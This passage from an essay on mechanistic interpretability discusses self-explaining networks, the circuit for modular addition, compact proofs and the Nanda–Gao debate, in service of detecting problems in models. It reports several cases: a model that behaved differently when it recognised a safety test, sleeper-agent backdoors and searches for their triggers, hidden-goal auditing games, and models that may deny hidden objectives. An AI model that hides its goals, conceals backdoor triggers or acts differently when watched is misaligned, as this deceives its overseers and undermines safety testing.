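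Like any quine, such a network could reproduce itself perfectly without explaining anything. A network whose weights are all zero and that outputs zero for every position reproduces itself perfectly and does nothing else. When Chang and Lipson also trained their network to classify handwritten digits, training favoured classification at the expense of reproduction.

In a *self-referential weight matrix*, the network changes its weights while it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in the early 1990s, and Kazuki Irie and colleagues published a modern version in 2022. At each step, the table W multiplies the input and produces an output together with two vectors, k and q, and a step size β. Leaving out some scaling, the table then changes by

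β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

This rank-one change moves the table's response to k towards its response to q. Irie and colleagues used it to learn from a few examples and to play video games, tasks where adapting quickly helps a network.

The network uses its own weights to compute how to change them, but this doesn't require a description of what they do. Ordinary training also adjusts every weight without producing an explanation of any of them. These designs show that a network can read and even change all of its weights and still be unable to identify which ones connect France with Paris.

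### Experiments on a frozen copy

A language model that works as an agent can study its weights by experiment instead of only by inspection. It can load a frozen copy of itself, set some weights to zero, run the copy on test prompts and compare the outputs. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability and introspective interpretability, in which models interpret themselves, as separate research orientations. An agent that investigates a copy of itself would combine them.

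Experiments could recover some of what the adapter missed in the study by Goel and colleagues. The adapter could name the hidden topic but never the three-digit secret code that triggered it. An agent that knew the format could try all 1,000 codes and check when the topic appears. With 20 questions per code, this would take only 20,000 short replies. But each additional digit would multiply the work by ten, and if the trigger could be any sentence, the agent couldn't try them all. It would need a search that learns from partial success. Goel and colleagues report that such searches have shown promise for finding triggers, and they suggest giving agents an adapter as one tool among several. The agent could then search for prompts that bring out the topic the adapter names.

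An agent that spent a minute experimenting on each of the 10,000 parts in the four-layer model would finish in a week. But the parts form about 50 million pairs, and testing one pair per second would take more than a year and a half. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours by hand and hope to automate the rest. Their method already shows which parts are necessary for a given token, so an agent could test only those.

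Fast experiments are useful only if their conclusions are right. Tan reports that agents can already run interpretability experiments, and describes reviewing their results as the new bottleneck. One way to reduce that work is to make each conclusion pass a test that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this when they had a language model write rules for individual weights. Only 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one sparse model had a rule that passed reliably, so most of the plausible-sounding rules would have misled anyone who accepted them unchecked.

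Another way to test any discovery method is to fine-tune a model to have a known property and check whether the method finds it. Goel and colleagues point out that this is possible because adding a known property is much easier than discovering an unknown one. The same tests would work for an agent studying its own model or another. Since the agent's evidence comes from measurements, it gains no obvious advantage from studying itself. It also doesn't need to be larger than the model it studies, as long as it can load and run that model.

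### When the explanation changes the target

Training a model to explain itself changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁, so the trained model has learned to describe θ₀ rather than itself. Belinda Li and colleagues therefore kept the original model fixed and trained only a copy to explain it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they consider an explanation of the original model more useful than strict consistency. The change does no harm if people keep using θ₀ for their work and use θ₁ only to explain it, but it becomes a problem when one network has to do both.

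One could then measure what the features of θ₁ respond to, train the model on the new descriptions to get θ₂, and repeat. If each round moves the weights at most half as far as the round before, the total movement is at most twice the first step, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the weights converge. The descriptions would then fit the model that gives them. But if each round moves the weights as far as the last, they may drift or cycle indefinitely.

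One result suggests that the steps would shrink. In the earlier comparison of readers, the features of Llama-3.1-8B changed little under instruction tuning. If the same holds here, most descriptions of θ₀ would still be correct for θ₁, and the second round would have little to correct. The circuits that produce the explanations are a likely exception because the training changes them most, and a strict self-explanation would have to cover them too.

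Chang and Lipson tried something similar with weights instead of descriptions. They repeatedly replaced their network's weights with its own predictions of them, and got the best results by alternating this with ordinary training. Their case also shows that stability is not enough, since a network whose weights are all zero is perfectly stable. A language model might likewise come to agree with its descriptions by becoming simpler and less capable, so someone would have to check after each round that it could still do its original tasks.

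The adapters of Goel and colleagues suggest a way to limit the problem. The adapter is separate from the weights it describes, so removing it restores the target exactly. While in place, it can still interfere with the change it is supposed to report, which the researchers list as a weakness of the design. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter would have fewer than 50 million weights, under 1% of the model's total, and only these would remain unexplained.

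An adapter is itself a weight change, so in principle a second adapter could learn to describe the first, a third could learn to describe the second, and so on. The readers in this regress would not have to grow, since each adapter could be the same size as the last. Training them would require thousands of explaining adapters with known descriptions as examples. Goel and colleagues did not try this, and their results on topics and headlines suggest that training on other kinds of weight change instead is unlikely to work.

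## What can be done with a partial interpretation

Under the coverage premise, an account of only some of a network's parts does not count as an interpretation. The LessWrong commenter did not name a purpose for which such an account would be inadequate, but how much of the network must be read depends on the purpose. Building an alarm for one kind of behaviour, for example, requires reading much less of the network than writing a program to replace all of it.

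### Watching for one property, or changing it

The smallest task is to detect a property that someone can already define and illustrate with examples. A linear probe at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B can do this with one weight for every two million in the model. Researchers can measure its error rate on held-out labelled examples without interpreting the rest of the network. Barez and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Certain internal features sometimes showed the problem before behavioural tests did. A negative result from a probe is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the network may represent the same property in another direction or at another layer.

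Changing a model's behaviour can require just as little interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a safety test, which made the test results hard to interpret. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found a direction that affects this recognition and used it to suppress the recognition and see how the model behaved otherwise. They did not have a full account of how the model recognises a test.

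Correcting a single fact requires finding where the network uses it. The J-lens swaps produced the expected new answer on 70% of prompts in Sonnet 4.5, but swapping "Spanish" for "French" did not stop the model from writing in Spanish. An edit therefore has to change every form of the information that the behaviour depends on. It must also be checked for side effects, but ordinary tests on unrelated tasks can do that without interpreting more of the network.

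### Searching for an unknown flaw

Nobody can say in advance how much of a network they must read to find a flaw they cannot yet describe. But they can stop once they find it, and a flaw that leaves many traces is easier to find. Suppose a flaw involves ten parts of a network and a reader would recognise it from any one of them. A reader who examines a random half of the network's parts then has a 99.9% chance of finding it. If the flaw were recognisable from only one of the ten, the chance would be 50%.

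Assuming that a reader would recognise the flaw is optimistic, since the activation readers that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help predict odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. Searches have been more successful when researchers planted the flaw themselves. Barez and colleagues describe an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams used different techniques, so the organisers could compare how well each one worked.

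*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures how much a crosscoder's features affect one another inside MLP neurons. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one list of features for many layers at once, and ideally those features act separately. In initial tests, the interactions were significant in "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears. Such interactions could be another sign that helps pick out a suspicious model without an explanation of what is wrong with it.

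### A small network worked out completely

Replacing a component with code is harder, because the code has to give the right output on every input that matters. The best example is the network that __RicG__ cited in the 2023 thread. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a one-layer transformer, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Going by its published dimensions, it has about 230,000 weights and 512 MLP neurons. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so the researchers could test every one.

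The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. With 7 numbers instead of 113, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus two steps (102.9°). The answer is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

The network has no direct way to add angles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with a rule from trigonometry:

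cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

Here w is the size of one step. For a = 5 and b = 4, the right-hand side is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar rule gives the sine. The embedding table supplies the cosines and sines of the two inputs, and the attention and MLP layers multiply and combine them. The output tables then give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

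Some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network repeats the calculation at several *frequencies*. At frequency 2, consecutive numbers are two steps apart on the circle instead of one. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 on a circle of seven numbers.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
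| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The best wrong answer scores 0.38 below the right one with one frequency and 1.60 below it with two. With 113 numbers and a single frequency, some wrong answer would always score 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that scores well at one of them tends to score badly at the others.

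Nanda and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for this account. They found regular waves throughout the network, and the embedding table made appreciable use of only six of 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered later on. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, were enough to reproduce the table that converts MLP activations into scores, with an error below 0.55% of the table's size. The activations along those directions closely followed the predicted waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation.

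The fourth kind of evidence came from changing the network. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing nearly everything else lowered it by 70%.

The first of these replacements is a measured example of the mixture that __RicG__ expected, in which code replaces some components and the remaining 79 neurons stay unchanged. The 70% improvement means that the simplified version leaves out small errors that the network makes, so it is better for adding numbers than for predicting this network's mistakes.

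Understanding the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track how it formed during training. The network was trained on 30% of the pairs, which it first memorised. It began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as *grokking*. The researchers measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies and found that the adding circuit had been forming since about pass 1,400. The jump came as training removed what the network had memorised.

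### Full reverse engineering since 2023

The researchers did a lot of manual work on this one small network, and the result did not automatically apply even to other networks with the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found a second method of modular addition, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above. A network can also use several methods side by side. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work to group operations, the general class that includes modular addition.

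Earlier studies had found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' choice of frequencies, which suited addition. When analyzed with frequencies suited to multiplication, the embedding of a one-layer transformer was sparse and its neurons fell into clear groups. The network was turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

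In the seven-number case, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3 after division by 7. For instance, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. Dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. The remainders repeat every six exponents, so the network can add the exponents on a circle as before.

These are still one-layer networks with tasks that fit on a single line. Researchers have traced some behaviours in larger models, such as the circuits for quotation marks and nested lists in weight-sparse transformers, but those are a small part of what the models do. Barez and colleagues say that research aimed at complete understanding still gets its results mainly in small, controlled settings, and that it is unclear whether those results will transfer to the most capable models.

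### Can the rest of a network become code?

In the thread under *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, __RicG__ treated modular addition, which a few lines of code can do faster, as typical of what networks learn. __RicG__ compared training to evolution, which never produced steel bones because no series of small useful changes leads to them, though a designer can skip those intermediate steps. On this view, even a network's learned search procedure would probably be worse than ordinary search code.

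A critic in the thread replied that arithmetic is a special case because people know exactly how it works, so a short program can do it. The core of planning, a search through possible moves, also fits in a short program, but the search succeeds only because large networks estimate which moves are promising. The critic thought those estimates could not be compressed much further, and added that converting a network to code would lose its ability to keep learning. __RicG__ answered that the post was about algorithms a network has already learned, and asked for an example of one that works better in a network than as code.

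Any network is already code in one sense, since a program can list its weights and do the multiplications. The disagreement is about whether a much shorter or faster program exists. A much shorter one is unlikely for stored facts. At the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 2 gigabytes of facts, and a program that answered the same questions would have to include those facts as data. It could look up each fact very quickly, but it would first have to work out which fact a sentence refers to, which is the kind of task the critic had in mind.

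Later attempts to decompose language models also support the critic. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues was about as long as the tables it described, and most of the weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled had no short, reliable rule. These results do not rule out a shorter program, since multiplication also looked irregular until someone found the right frequencies for it.

__RicG__'s narrower claim, that code can replace some components while the rest remain uninterpreted, has better support. The 433 neurons are an example in a small network, and the critic accepted that being right about some functions was enough for the post's argument. But the gain may be small. If code replaced a tenth of a network's computation and took no time to run, the network would be only 11% faster. The sudden rise in ability that __RicG__ feared would require either replacing a much larger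 share of the computation or improving a component in a way that made the whole system more capable.

### Proving that something never happens

Proving that something is absent from a network seems to be the purpose that most clearly requires reading all of it, because any unread part might contain an exception. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much shorter such a proof can be when the network is understood. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most.

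A *compact proof* is a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy and takes less work than running the network on every input. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (16.8 million) sequences and requires no understanding of it. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence they stand for. The number of cases then grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends on a number's size. They put all numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case for that group.

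| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Group the small numbers as well | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder estimate of the remainder | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that everything it leaves unexplained takes the most harmful value possible. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of work, but the better one separates some quantities into an average and a small variation around it, and assumes the worst only about the variation. Gross and colleagues also compared networks under proofs of the same length, and the guarantee tended to be higher where the simplified account of attention was closer to what the network did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a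 general test for explanations, in which explanations do better if they are both accurate and simple.

Worst-case error bounds become much looser in deeper networks. Suppose that each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds an unexplained error of up to 0.01. After ten layers, the bound is 10.23. The real error may be tiny because random errors partly cancel, but a proof can use that only if someone can show why they cancel. Even in the one-layer networks, Gross and colleagues got a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error when they approximated four tables separately and combined the worst cases. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

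*Interactions between crosscoder features* applies the method to language models with tens of millions of weights, using a crosscoder in place of a handwritten explanation. The proof is simplest if one feature dominates each neuron at any moment. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature had on average 30% of the total influence on a neuron. A training penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The resulting guarantees are useful for a single MLP layer, but the errors add up so much across the whole model that the guarantee for it is vacuous.

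Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar limit by a different method. They proved upper bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from GPT-2's activations anywhere in a region around a given sentence. At layer 1 the bound was typically below 1 for every entry of the vector, and it grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest throughout the region. Their verifiers cannot yet handle a full model, so they treated each layer separately.

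None of these results is a proof of absence. A guarantee of 95.31% still allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Proving that a language model never deceives anyone would require a guarantee without exceptions and a mathematical definition of deception.

Compact proofs change what the coverage premise requires. A proof has to account for the whole network, but it can leave a part unexplained if someone can show that the part is too weak to alter the result. The method in the first row of the table explains nothing and gives the best guarantee, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that method to work.

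### The case for partial understanding and the case for complete understanding

Neel Nanda, who reverse engineered the adding network, now argues against making complete understanding the goal. His team at Google DeepMind announced the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, tasks on today's models that resemble those problems. The hidden-goal exercise is one example. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and design new ones only if these fail. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

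Nanda's main reason is that a reader always misses something. Current tools leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers have no ground truth for checking how much of the important content is in that part. He suspects that models contain some clean structure and a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. If a model has a million features and a reader understands 99.9% of them, a thousand remain, and nobody knows whether deception requires one of those. Failing to find a suspicious circuit is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, even though finding one can be good evidence of a problem. Nanda is less sure about the distant future, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

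He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous cases and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. A check on a model's internals is likely to make different mistakes from a check on its behaviour, so it can be worth having even if it is no more accurate.

Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the more ambitious goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really happening. He also argues that claims of the programme's failure are exaggerated, since circuits have become both simpler and more faithful. Barez and colleagues summarise the wider argument that a partial account cannot rule out hidden failures in future systems. Gao accepts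 that today's tools fall far short of the goal, and he plans to start with loose measures of how well an explanation matches the network and tighten them as methods improve.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the compromise between these positions. A tool that puts activations into words may improve a score on a proxy task even if the thoughts it reports are made up. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score by whatever means work best.

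Nanda and Gao both think that current methods cannot rule out hidden deception, and both see value in a method that could. They differ on whether complete understanding is close enough to justify the effort. The evidence so far is more favourable to Nanda, because the models that have been completely interpreted have one layer and the guarantees fail for whole models. But his argument is about being highly confident that a model is safe. Detecting a known property, correcting a behaviour or investigating a strange reply doesn't require that confidence, and progress on Gao's programme would help with those tasks too.

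### Checking what a network says about itself

A network's report about itself is the easiest partial interpretation to get, because anyone can ask for one in an ordinary chat. But the report is itself an output that needs explaining. Barez and colleagues point out that training teaches models to write fluent, helpful explanations, which need not match the computation behind an answer. The wording of the question can change the explanation, and a model may be confident about processes it cannot observe. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", the model gave reasons for choosing a word that the researchers had inserted.

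Consistent answers to differently worded questions are a good sign that a model's report is right, but the model can repeat the same mistake every time. An *intervention* tests the report against something other than the model's own words. Suppose a model answers 8 and reports that it was thinking of a spider's legs. The experimenter uses a separate method to find the representation of "spider" and replaces it with the one for "ant". If the report is right, the answer should change to 6. To check that the disturbance alone did not cause the change, the experimenter also tries replacing an unrelated concept, which should leave the answer at 8.

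If the answer stays at 8 after the swap to "ant", the report may be false, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong representation. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several methods, such as by checking whether a probe can find the information cited in the model's explanation. They also recommend checking whether a model's confidence in its explanations matches how often those explanations are right.

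Some denials can be tested in the same way. If a model says that a hint in the question had no influence, researchers can delete the hint and see whether the answer changes. But "I have no hidden goal" doesn't name anything to delete or replace. To test it, researchers would have to intervene on every component that might contain such a goal, which brings back the problem of proving an absence. A model with a hidden goal may also have a reason to deny it. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives or deceptive reasoning.

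"Can a Neural Network Interpret Itself?" presents self-reports as more useful for suggesting explanations to test and for picking out cases that deserve a closer look. In experiments, models trained to disclose hidden objectives have done so with high accuracy. The researchers could check those reports because they already knew the objectives, which they don't when a model's objectives are in question.
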